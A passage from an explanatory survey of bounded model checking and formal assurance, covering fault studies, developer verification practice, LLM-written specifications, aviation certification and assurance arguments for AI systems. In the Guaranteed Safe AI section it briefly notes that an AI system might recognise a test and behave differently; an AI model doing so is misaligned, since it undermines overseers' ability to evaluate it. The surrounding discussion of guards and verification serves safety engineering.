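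For distributed systems, which run on many machines, the relevant size is the number of machines. In 2014, Yuan and colleagues examined 198 randomly sampled failures that users had reported in five such systems, including Cassandra and HBase. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98 per cent of the failures, and two were enough for 84 per cent. About 90 per cent needed no more than three input events.

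### Faults missing from the samples

Yuan and colleagues studied only failures that people had encountered and reported, and Kuhn and colleagues likewise used records of reported faults. NIST notes that, in its collection of these studies, only the one on an aircraft collision-avoidance system used faults planted by researchers. A fault that needs ten conditions to coincide occurs less often than one that needs two and is harder to diagnose, so fewer of these faults end up in the records.

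Fault records can greatly overstate the share of faults that show up in small cases. Suppose that half of a program's faults show up in small cases and half only in large ones, and that users find 90 per cent of the first group but 5 per cent of the second. About 95 per cent of the recorded faults will then come from the first group.

The differences between Kuhn's samples fit this explanation. Only 3 per cent of the faults in medical devices, which had hundreds of users, needed more than two conditions. The browser and the server had tens of millions of users, and their shares were 24 and 30 per cent. Heavy use may have exposed the simple faults early, leaving harder ones for later reports. Four kinds of software are too few to establish this, and they differ in size and purpose.

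Some faults appear only on large inputs. Java's standard binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array, contained one for about nine years, until 2006. It added two positions in the array to find the midpoint, and the sum overflowed if the array had more than about a billion elements. No test on arrays of up to ten elements could have found this, but a check that also made the integers smaller could have. With 4-bit integers, which go up to 7, the same code fails on an array of five elements, because searching for the last one requires the sum 4 + 4. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on which quantities the analyst makes small.

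These studies are good evidence that exhaustively checking small cases finds faults efficiently. They are much weaker evidence that a program that passes has no faults, because that claim depends on the faults missing from the records.

### Trained networks and long-running agents

Kuhn and colleagues claim that testing small combinations amounts to exhaustive testing only when the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and each variable has a small set of discrete values. A neural network that takes real-valued inputs fails the condition on variables, and an agent that acts over hundreds of turns fails the condition on sequences.

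A network also adds up contributions from all its inputs, so a failure can depend on hundreds of them at once. Suppose a classifier's score for "7" is 1 point ahead of its rivals, and each of the image's 784 pixels has a weight of 0.05 in that lead. If every pixel moves by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the lead shrinks by 784 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.96 and the answer changes. If only six pixels change, the lead shrinks by at most 0.3, even if they move all the way from 0 to 1, so testing every combination of six pixels would not reveal this weakness.

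A sorting program can run on a list of three elements, but a classifier trained on 784-pixel images has no smaller case to check. Verifiers instead shrink the region they check around an image, and nothing in the fault studies suggests that a network robust within a small region is also robust within a larger one.

This reasoning applies to some parts of an agent but not others. The software that enforces its tool policy is ordinary code with a few states, and the faulty approval policy described earlier failed after four actions. But some limits matter only after many actions. If the agent may spend up to £100 and each purchase costs £1, a missing check on the total does no harm until the 101st purchase.

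There is even less reason to expect small counterexamples for the language model itself. A loop repeats the same operation, but a model's response at turn 200 depends on everything in its context by then. Even a three-token phrase that triggers a harmful response can be hard to find, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^14 such phrases, too many to try them all. The fault samples date from 2014 or earlier and contain no failures of language-model agents, so a developer who relies on a small bound for the model's behaviour needs separate evidence.

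### What developers check in practice

*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines how open-source developers use bounded model checking. It analyses 2,005 verification artifacts from 24 projects, 12 in C that use CBMC and 12 in Rust that use Kani, a similar tool. An artifact is one harness with its source files, settings and contracts. The projects include encryption libraries, operating systems and a database. The researchers favoured popular, mature projects, so average practice may be worse.

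The median harness is seven lines long. Fifty-four per cent of the artifacts set an explicit loop bound. Among these, the median of the largest bound is two, although one artifact sets a bound of 1,515. Only three of the 24 projects contain any loop invariants, which could extend a proof to loops of any length.

A bound of two doesn't necessarily mean that the check missed longer executions, because all 24 projects use unwinding assertions and only two of the artifacts that finished failed one. But the harness's assumptions may keep the loops short. If a harness allows only lists with one element, a bound of two is enough, but the result doesn't cover lists with two elements. An assessor learns more from the permitted inputs than from the bound. In this sample, 63 per cent of artifacts explicitly restrict the inputs, and 31 per cent replace some function with a simpler model.

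Which properties a project checks depends heavily on the tool. Projects enabled nearly all the checks that are on by default. C projects enabled about half of the optional checks, and Rust projects enabled none. FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, lacks some newer checks because it uses a version of CBMC that predates them. Most projects also wrote their own properties. All the Rust projects have some harnesses that check whether a function returns the correct result, but only half the C projects do. For the other C projects, "verified" may mean only that a function never misuses memory, even if its results are wrong.

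When Kolyakov and colleagues ran the artifacts, 1,948 finished within their limits, in a median time of under a second, and none reported a violated property. Developers normally fix whatever a check reports before they publish, so this result does not measure how many faults the code contains.

The median artifact covers 98 per cent of the lines that its harness could reach. Across whole projects, however, the share of functions covered fell steeply as projects grew, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The researchers counted a function as covered if any artifact ran at least one of its lines. The projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions, but no project's artifacts cover more than 264, which would be about 2 per cent of the largest project. The 98 per cent figure therefore describes how thoroughly developers check the parts they choose. In FreeRTOS-Kernel, 65 per cent of the artifacts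 concern a single module.

### Specification errors and a vacuous proof

Kolyakov and colleagues also found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten of the 24 projects. Verification still completed successfully in 34 of the 35. A language model flagged suspicious properties and one of the researchers reviewed them, so the model may have missed some errors.

In 24 harnesses, the property itself was wrong. One, from the encryption library s2n-tls, was meant to check that two bytes had been combined correctly into one number:

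`(hi << 8) | lo == *dest`

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so this expression compares only `lo` with the result and then combines the answer with the upper byte. If `hi` is 1 and `lo` is 0, the correct result is 256, but the expression counts as true for any result, even 7, because the upper byte alone makes it non-zero. Three other harnesses used `=`, which assigns a value, instead of `==`, which compares two.

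In the other 11, the developers had restricted the check wrongly. The clearest case comes from x86_64, a Rust library for working with processor hardware. Some addresses should make a function panic, which means stop with an error, and the developers wanted to check ordinary addresses separately. With A and B standing for two different addresses, their harness defined

p = (address ≠ A) or (address ≠ B)

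and told the solver to consider only inputs for which p equals a setting called `panic_mode`. That setting is false in the proof of ordinary behaviour. But p is always true. If the address is A, it differs from B, and if it is B, it differs from A. The solver therefore had to consider only inputs for which true equals false, and there are none.

The proof was vacuous, meaning it succeeded only because there were no inputs to check. The assumptions contradicted each other, so the bounded model checking formula had no solution whatever the property was, and the same harness would have "proved" a false property too.

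That suggests testing a proof by adding an always-false assertion at the same point as the real one. If verification still succeeds, no execution reaches that point. Coverage reports can also help. Of the 124 artifacts that covered less than half of their reachable lines, eight were vacuous. But neither method would detect the error in s2n-tls, where the solver examines every input and runs every line but checks the wrong property. To catch that error, a developer could deliberately make the function omit the upper byte. The proof should then fail, but it would still succeed, showing that the property is wrong.

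### How many known vulnerabilities the proofs expose

Testing small bounds on code with known faults is a sounder way to judge them. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues did this in *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) for memory safety in four operating systems for small devices: FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. A unit proof checks one function and the functions it calls in the same file, and replaces the rest of the system with assumptions.

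One researcher chose 89 published vulnerabilities and undid the fixes. The others wrote 73 unit proofs for the affected code, knowing that each piece had a fault but not what it was. They set every loop bound to 1 at first and raised a bound only where lines remained uncovered. If CBMC reported a violation that came from an unrealistic input, they added the weakest assumption that ruled it out.

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
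|---|---|
| Exposed by the original proof | 66 (74%) |
| Exposed after raising a loop or string bound | 5 |
| Exposed after adding another source file | 3 |
| Not exposed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Not exposed for other reasons | 5 |

The proofs also found 19 new defects, and maintainers had fixed five of them by the time the paper appeared. This is strong evidence that small bounds find real faults in code already in use. Of the 92 loops that needed their own bound, 63 per cent needed a bound of only 2 or 3. Loops over linked lists or data of varying length never needed more than 3, as the small scope hypothesis would predict. Loops that process text or run a fixed number of times needed bounds of up to 65.

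The five vulnerabilities that required higher bounds show that a bound can be too small even when it gives full coverage. Most involved copying text into a fixed-size buffer. If the buffer holds 16 characters, two passes through the loop run every line of the code, but the overflow happens on the seventeenth. The bound was raised only until coverage was full, so the proof found no error. An unwinding assertion would have failed if the text could be longer than the bound.

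Memory was a bigger obstacle than loop bounds. In six of the ten cases where CBMC ran out of memory, the fault involved code in another file, and the check became too large once the researchers added that code. A unit proof can therefore succeed and still miss a fault that depends on how several units work together. CBMC could not detect two more vulnerabilities because it doesn't support `sprintf`, a common text-formatting function.

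The experiment measures detection of one type of fault in functions known to contain one. It can't measure how many faults remain in a new function after a clean proof, because that also depends on how many the function had to begin with. The 89 vulnerabilities were all published, so they are another sample of faults that somebody had found.

The median proof covered 185 lines of code and took only 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run. But experts can get such proofs wrong. Amusuo and colleagues compared eight of their proofs with the ones FreeRTOS engineers had written for the same code. One of the engineers' proofs covered only 11 per cent of the code, because an assumption fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value. Nobody had used a coverage report to check whether the proof was complete.

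### Contracts proposed by a language model

Most of the human effort in these proofs goes into writing assumptions and choosing bounds, and code written by a language model often has no specification. BMC-Agent, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Model Checking*, uses a language model for this work. The model proposes a contract for each function, the loop bounds, the checks to run and the called functions to include. CBMC or a similar tool then checks the function.

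Their example is a function that reads four bytes from memory, starting at an address p. It has no length check of its own. BMC-Agent would handle it as follows:

1. The language model proposes the precondition that p is not null, meaning that it points somewhere.
2. The solver finds a counterexample in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes.
3. BMC-Agent checks whether any caller in the program can produce that situation. None can, because the callers check the length first.
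4. The model proposes a stronger precondition, that four bytes are readable, and the solver proves the function safe under it.
5. When BMC-Agent checks the callers, each must establish this precondition before it calls the function.

The fourth step is risky, because a strong enough precondition can make any counterexample disappear. If a caller could pass three bytes, the new precondition would hide a real fault. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check whether the observed callers satisfy the new condition. It can't check callers outside the program, so if the function is public, someone else's code may still pass a short buffer.

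BMC-Agent reports a counterexample as a fault only after it passes further checks. The system replaces the simplified functions with the real ones, follows the inputs back through the callers and tries to reproduce the failure in a running program. A language model then judges whether the situation is realistic.

Sun and colleagues first compared BMC-Agent with established verifiers on standard benchmarks. On 27 tasks from an Amazon library, BMC-Agent and CBMC alone each proved 18 of the 20 safe programs and found all seven errors. BMC-Agent was more useful on 29 Linux drivers, each with a known reachable error.

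| Tool | Errors found | Wrongly reported safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent with CBMC | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| BMC-Agent with ESBMC | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| CPAchecker | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| ESBMC | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| CBMC | 10 | 0 | 19 |

The first and last rows use the same solver, so the eight additional errors come from how BMC-Agent divided up the work and set up the checks.

BMC-Agent also checked 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written largely with AI. It produced 43 reports, and manual review confirmed 21 of them. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, produced 120 reports, of which 20 were correct. A larger share of BMC-Agent's reports were correct, but it confirmed none of the six faults that FM-Agent found in how functions report errors or order their operations. On a sample of 47 functions with 11 confirmed faults, BMC-Agent found only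 two of the faults when it used fixed settings instead of settings chosen by a language model.

The researchers proposed 42 fixes for Linux, and its maintainers had accepted 14 of them by 23 November 2026. The researchers also confirmed 68 faults in 11 other projects, including seven in a C compiler that Claude had mostly written. The Linux fixes are the best evidence here because people outside the research project reviewed them.

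Nearly all of this evidence concerns finding faults. BMC-Agent also reports functions as "verified clean", including some in the encryption library OpenSSL. Sun and colleagues explain that the checked properties hold within the loop bound and under the inferred specification, and that the results are "not unbounded proofs of program correctness". With CBMC, the system never reported a safe result on the 36 benchmark tasks that contained an error, but the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The benchmark also supplied the property in those tasks, so they don't test whether the language model would have written the right one.

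That matters less for memory safety. The rule that a program must not read past the end of a buffer is built into the tool, so the language model can undermine the result only through its assumptions, bounds and models of other functions. If the language model also has to specify what the function should compute, it can copy a mistake from the program into the specification.

### Whether generated specifications say what was meant

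Suppose a program should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, but its loop stops one short. A faithful specification requires the result to be n(n + 1)/2, so the program fails verification. If the specification requires only that the result is never negative, it is too weak and the program passes. If a language model writes the specification from the code and gives the result as n(n − 1)/2, the program also passes, because the model has copied the mistake.

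Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens using 1,403 short C programs from programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. They gave each program and its written requirement to three language models, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. They then checked the program against the specification using Frama-C, a verifier that uses loop invariants and so needs no loop bound.

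| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 235 (26%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 222 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 219 (24%) |

More than half of the programs that passed with GPT-5.4-mini were wrong, as were about a fifth of those that passed with GPT-5.5. These shares depend on the benchmark, which has almost two wrong programs for every correct one, but they show that a proof against a generated specification can be weak evidence that a program is correct. Of the 185 false passes, 111 occurred because the specification followed the faulty code and 74 because it was too weak.

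The counts of faithful specifications are less certain. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically by running up to 40 test cases for each program, and the classifications agreed only moderately with human judgement. The method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

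Hiding the code would stop a model from copying the code's mistakes. But when the models saw only the requirement and the function's inputs and outputs, just 9 per cent of their specifications for correct programs passed, and none did for programs with nested loops. The verifier needs loop invariants, which are hard to write without seeing the loop. The researchers then had the model work out the expected result from the requirement before looking at the code, but this barely changed the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs. Adding rounds of feedback from the verifier and a second language model raised the share from 25 to 29 per cent overall, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the feedback.

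## What safety standards and assurance arguments accept

In regulated industries, a proof counts towards approval only if a reviewer accepts its specification, its assumptions and the tool behind it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. Certifiers rely on standards, in which expert panels explain how to show compliance. In 2020, most of these standards had little or nothing on autonomy. Aviation already had detailed rules for proofs about ordinary software, and European regulators are now writing rules for neural networks.

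### Proofs about aircraft software

Civil aviation authorities accept compliance with DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software meets the regulations. The standard's requirements grow with the harm a failure could cause. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, counts 71 objectives for software whose failure would be catastrophic. A supplement, DO-333 (RTCA, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, 2011), lets developers meet some of these objectives with proofs instead of reviews or tests. The 2011 edition is still current.

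*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) sets out the draft requirements. A developer must use notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of each method, and describe and justify every assumption, including those about the target computer and the range of the data. According to the final text, as quoted in *Relation to safety standards* by the tool vendor AbsInt, a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true".

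Standards can therefore accept an incomplete method. If it returns "unknown" for a property, the developer gets no credit for that property and has to use another method. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Dassault-Aviation did this in trials on flight control software for business jets. An over-approximating analysis proved about 85 per cent of a few hundred assertions, and a theorem prover handled the rest.

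Bounded results are harder to classify. Brown and colleagues write that a proof implies that "all execution cases are taken into account". By that definition, a bounded check can count as a proof if the requirement itself has a limit, such as a response within ten steps, or if unwinding assertions show that no execution exceeds the bound. Otherwise the bound is an assumption about how long the software runs, and the developer has to justify it like any other. Collins Aerospace (2019) used the bounded model checker CBMC to automate reviews of generated code for aircraft health monitoring and expected the first certification use in 2020.

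Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that no test reaches may be unnecessary or may belong to a requirement that nobody wrote down. The measure makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four tasks. According to Moy and Ledinot, the developer must show that:

- every requirement has a proof whose assumptions hold
- the requirements specify an output for every input condition
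- the code has no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs
- no code lacks a requirement.

Someone also has to check that the formal property means the same thing as the original requirement. This review is the main protection against specification errors like the one in s2n-tls.

Proofs do not remove the need to test the finished program. Brown and colleagues write that testing will always be mandatory, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group, confirms in *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) that a proof doesn't change what developers must establish about that program. If the proof is about source code, they must also show that the compiler preserves the proved property. Airbus did so for proofs that replaced some unit tests on the A400M, A380 and A350, and it still tests how the units work together. Similarly, if a proof about a neural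 network assumes exact arithmetic, the developer would have to account for rounding on the aircraft's computer.

### Qualifying the tool

Moy and Ledinot write that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. Cofer gives a narrower account, in which DO-333 requires the method to be sound and leaves the tool to another standard, DO-330. The typical evidence for a method's soundness is peer-reviewed papers. A tool can still give false proofs when its method is sound, as ESBMC did because its implementation of k-induction was faulty.

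Under DO-330, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The table gives the qualification levels that Cofer lists, where 1 is the most demanding level and A denotes the most critical software.

| Software level | Tool that produces part of the software | Verifier whose result also justifies dropping other work | Any other verifier |
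|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a developer of level A software uses a verifier to prove that a calculation never overflows. The verifier needs only level 5 for the proof alone, but it needs level 4 if the developer also relies on the proof to remove the software's overflow checks, because a false proof would then do more harm.

At level 5, the user writes down what the tool should do and runs test cases to show that it does. At levels 1 to 4, the tool must meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software. Cofer presents the real requirement for verifiers as lower than formal methods researchers tend to assume. Test cases could easily miss a bug like ESBMC's.

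A proof certificate could give better evidence for less work. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated whether developers could qualify the certificate checker instead of the model checker. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* include a simulated qualification of the Kind 2 model checker.

### Rules for neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. Such proofs concern a stated set of inputs, so a proof that covers only a limited region can count, as can one from an incomplete verifier. But the standard does not set a minimum level of robustness, so a developer could follow it and prove robustness only to changes much smaller than the system will meet in use.

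In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that local robustness supports any useful claim about a self-driving car, because nobody can list in advance the inputs around which the network's output should stay the same. They see more promise in networks that replace a well-specified conventional system, as the ACAS Xu networks did.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) applied formal methods to the robustness of machine-learning models. Its industrial example estimated the remaining useful life of equipment. EASA links the project to its objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. Cofer (2023) says the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key objectives.

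A bounded proof could count here as evidence of stability within a region. It might show, for example, that a sensor error of up to 1 per cent never changes the estimated life by more than ten hours, but it would not show that the estimate is accurate. EASA and Collins Aerospace also concluded that the tools need further development before they scale to high-dimensional models.

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposed rules cover AI systems that assist people or work with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. A proposal indicates what EASA will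 want to see, but it doesn't give developers an approved way to claim credit for a proof. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA argues that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system.

The industry's standard for machine learning on aircraft, ARP6983 (also called ED-324), was still in development when Kirov presented *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* at the DATE conference in 2026. Until SAE and EUROCAE publish it, nobody can claim compliance or know for certain which proofs it will accept.

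Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, including protection, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not mention proofs or define "appropriate". A developer could offer a bounded robustness proof as evidence that a system resists such inputs, but would need other evidence of its accuracy and of how it handles faults.

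These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 does not bind aircraft directly, but EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains that article.

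### A bounded result in an assurance case

An assurance case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) first ask whether the requirements would make the system safe in its environment. They then list three claims to verify: that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation does no harm. A proof about a controller usually supports the second claim, so the case needs other evidence for the rest.

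The warehouse robot's developers want to claim that it stays at least half a metre from people throughout a shift. Their bounded check supports only the claim in the first row of this table.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| In the model, no run of up to 200 steps from a listed starting position violates the property | The bounded check |
| The verifier's verdict is right | A certificate that a separate checker accepts |
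| The robot runs the controller that the developers checked | Build records, and a margin for rounding |
| The robot returns to a listed position or stops safely by step 200 | Tests that try to make it run on |
| People, sensors and brakes stay within the model's limits | Measurements in the warehouse, and monitoring |
| Half a metre is far enough | Analysis of the robot's speed, weight and load |

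If the evidence for any row fails, the argument for the whole claim fails, although the robot may still be safe. A longer check would strengthen the evidence for only the first row and perhaps the fourth. Without the fifth row, the developers have no reason to think that what is true of the model is also true in the warehouse.

### How much doubt remains

The developers can combine most of these doubts in one inequality. Let V be the event that a run violates the property, and L the event that the run leaves the checked scope, by lasting too long or by breaking one of the model's assumptions. Let W be the event that the check or its model is wrong about what happens inside the scope. A run that stays in scope cannot violate the property if the check and the model are right. Every violation therefore involves L or W, so

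P(V) ≤ P(L or W) ≤ P(L) + P(W)

The second step holds even if L and W are related, because adding their probabilities counts any overlap twice, which can only make the total too high. If the developers put P(L) at 2 per cent and P(W) at 1 per cent, the probability of a violation is at most 3 per cent. The true figure may be much lower, since most runs that leave the scope may do no harm.

Suppose that 1.8 of the 2 percentage points come from people who walk faster than the model allows, and 0.2 from runs of more than 200 steps. A proof that covered runs of any length would then lower the ceiling only from 3 to 2.8 per cent. If the robot could instead detect fast walkers and stop safely nine times out of ten, the ceiling would fall to 1.38 per cent.

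The two probabilities also need different evidence. Developers can estimate P(L) by recording departures, and 149 independent runs without one support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that P(L) is below 2 per cent. P(W) is largely a matter of judgement, because a relevant bug in the verifier either exists or does not. It also doesn't grow with use. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one departure could be as high as 20 per cent, but P(W) stays at 1 per cent because all ten runs rely on the same check. The ceiling for the ten runs together is therefore 21 per cent.

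### Possible perfection

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) treat doubt about proofs similarly. They call a program perfect if it will never fail in operation. An assessor who has seen a proof can't be certain that the program is perfect but can give a probability that it is, such as 99 per cent.

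This is most useful when a simple guard protects a complex system. Suppose an AI controller fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the guard, which can stop the robot, has any fault at all. An accident requires the controller to fail and the guard to be imperfect, so its probability on each demand is at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. The multiplication is valid because the guard either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, and this has no effect on which demands defeat the controller. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be a mistake. Two controllers that each fail on one demand in 1,000 might both fail in the same thick fog, and then the pair would be no better than either alone.

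The two estimates can still share a weakness. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that one misunderstanding of the warehouse invalidates both, the ceiling rises roughly 100-fold, to about one in 1,000. Perfection must also cover the whole period of use. A guard checked for 200 steps is a candidate for perfection only over those steps. The corrected approval policy for the office agent is a better candidate, because its inductive invariant covers any number of actions.

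### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making proofs the main evidence that advanced AI is safe. The approach combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof certificate anyone can audit.

Verifiers can be graded by the strength of their guarantee, on a scale that runs from no quantitative guarantee, through testing and sampling, to formal proof. A bounded or probabilistic result can therefore have a place on the scale without being an absolute proof. BEAVER's interval for one prompt is a quantitative guarantee. A plain bounded check becomes one only when its developers also estimate how often the system will leave the scope they checked.

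Their main argument against relying on tests is that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. A proof covers every input in its scope, regardless of who chose the input or whether the system recognises a test.

Critics reply that the world model is the weak point. One of the programme's examples is a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that the risk of harm from any requested sequence stays below a limit. Fully predicting that harm would require modelling what an unfamiliar virus does in a human body over months or years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. In the near term, the critics expect guarantees only about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

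Supporters can answer that the model doesn't have to be exact. The framework allows for uncertainty, including unknowns that nobody can assign a probability to, and a cautious model may be enough. A DNA machine that makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't need a simulation of the body. However, people still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would block a great deal of harmless research. Seshia and colleagues' traffic example involves the same trade-off.

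The critics are arguing that P(W) in the inequality will be large or impossible to estimate for claims about the physical world. Their argument is convincing for claims about viruses and persuasion, but much less so for rules about a program's own actions, such as which tools an agent may call. Even there, an action can run without doing what it is described as doing, as happened when the bank's agent missed names on a sanctions list.

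Work in 2026 has not settled the dispute. Tuan and Sanyal's probabilistic check for business agents has nearly the same parts as the programme, but their pilot study did not test it. Dantas and colleagues found no formal guarantee that covers an agent's whole task.

### Layers of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that critical components need near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and surround them with simpler guards. The first guard may use some AI if simpler systems guard it in turn, and the last layer is conventional software that engineers can fully assure. They contrast this approach with attempts to make the AI component itself trustworthy, and accept that practical systems will fall between the two.

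Bounded verification suits this design because a guard can be small, with a clear specification and few states. A guard can also check during operation whether the conditions the proof assumed still hold, which directly reduces P(L). Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a system's operating conditions into very narrow sets so the assumptions in each are easier to check.

Guards are harder to assure when they depend on perception. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. If the guard and the driving system both miss a lorry in low sun, the guard gives no protection. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using different sensors and methods to make shared failures less likely, but an assessor can't use the possible-perfection calculation for a learned guard, because nobody has good reason to think it might be perfect.

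Guards can also make a system less useful. In the study that Dantas and colleagues cite, monitored agents rarely completed a task both safely and correctly. EASA's position is that evidence should match the reliance on the AI system. This fits the layered approach well, because the safety claim depends less on a network behind a dependable guard than on one that acts alone.

### The case for statistical evidence

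Tests on the real system avoid several of the doubts in the assurance case because they use the deployed arithmetic, the real sensors and the actual environment, and do not depend on a verifier. They also take little effort for moderate claims. After 99 independent, realistic runs with no violation, developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 3 per cent. The robot example had the same upper bound, but it needed a formal model, a proof and estimates of both kinds of doubt.

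Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure rate is very low. Catastrophic failures of airliners should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of surviving another n hours is only about 50 per cent. Showing by testing alone that an airliner meets this standard would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than 100 years even with 1,000 copies running at once.

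Assessors can draw stronger conclusions from failure-free testing by combining it with prior confidence that the system has no faults. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident of this before testing, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is at least 96 per cent, even under the worst-case assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. Without the prior confidence, the assumptions that give a 50 per cent chance of another n hours without a failure give only about a 9 per cent chance of another 10n.

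Developers can then proceed in stages. If they need confidence in the first year's few systems for 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing are enough. The first year's operation provides evidence for using more systems in the second year.

A proof can help justify the prior confidence, but only for the conditions it covers. If the robot's proof covers 20 seconds and nothing returns the robot to the conditions covered, the proof gives little reason to be 95 per cent confident about an eight-hour shift. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply at all to systems with learned components, because nobody understands them well enough to justify the prior confidence.

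Statistical claims also depend on the tests resembling real use. If an attacker writes the prompts, or a software update changes the model, the failure rate in past tests may be a poor guide to the next run. An update can invalidate a proof too, but a valid proof covers every input in its scope, however often each occurs. The two kinds of evidence can therefore support different parts of the same case. For an agent that handles refunds, a proof could show that the software never pays more than £100 without approval, while tests estimate how often the agent sends a smaller refund to the wrong person.
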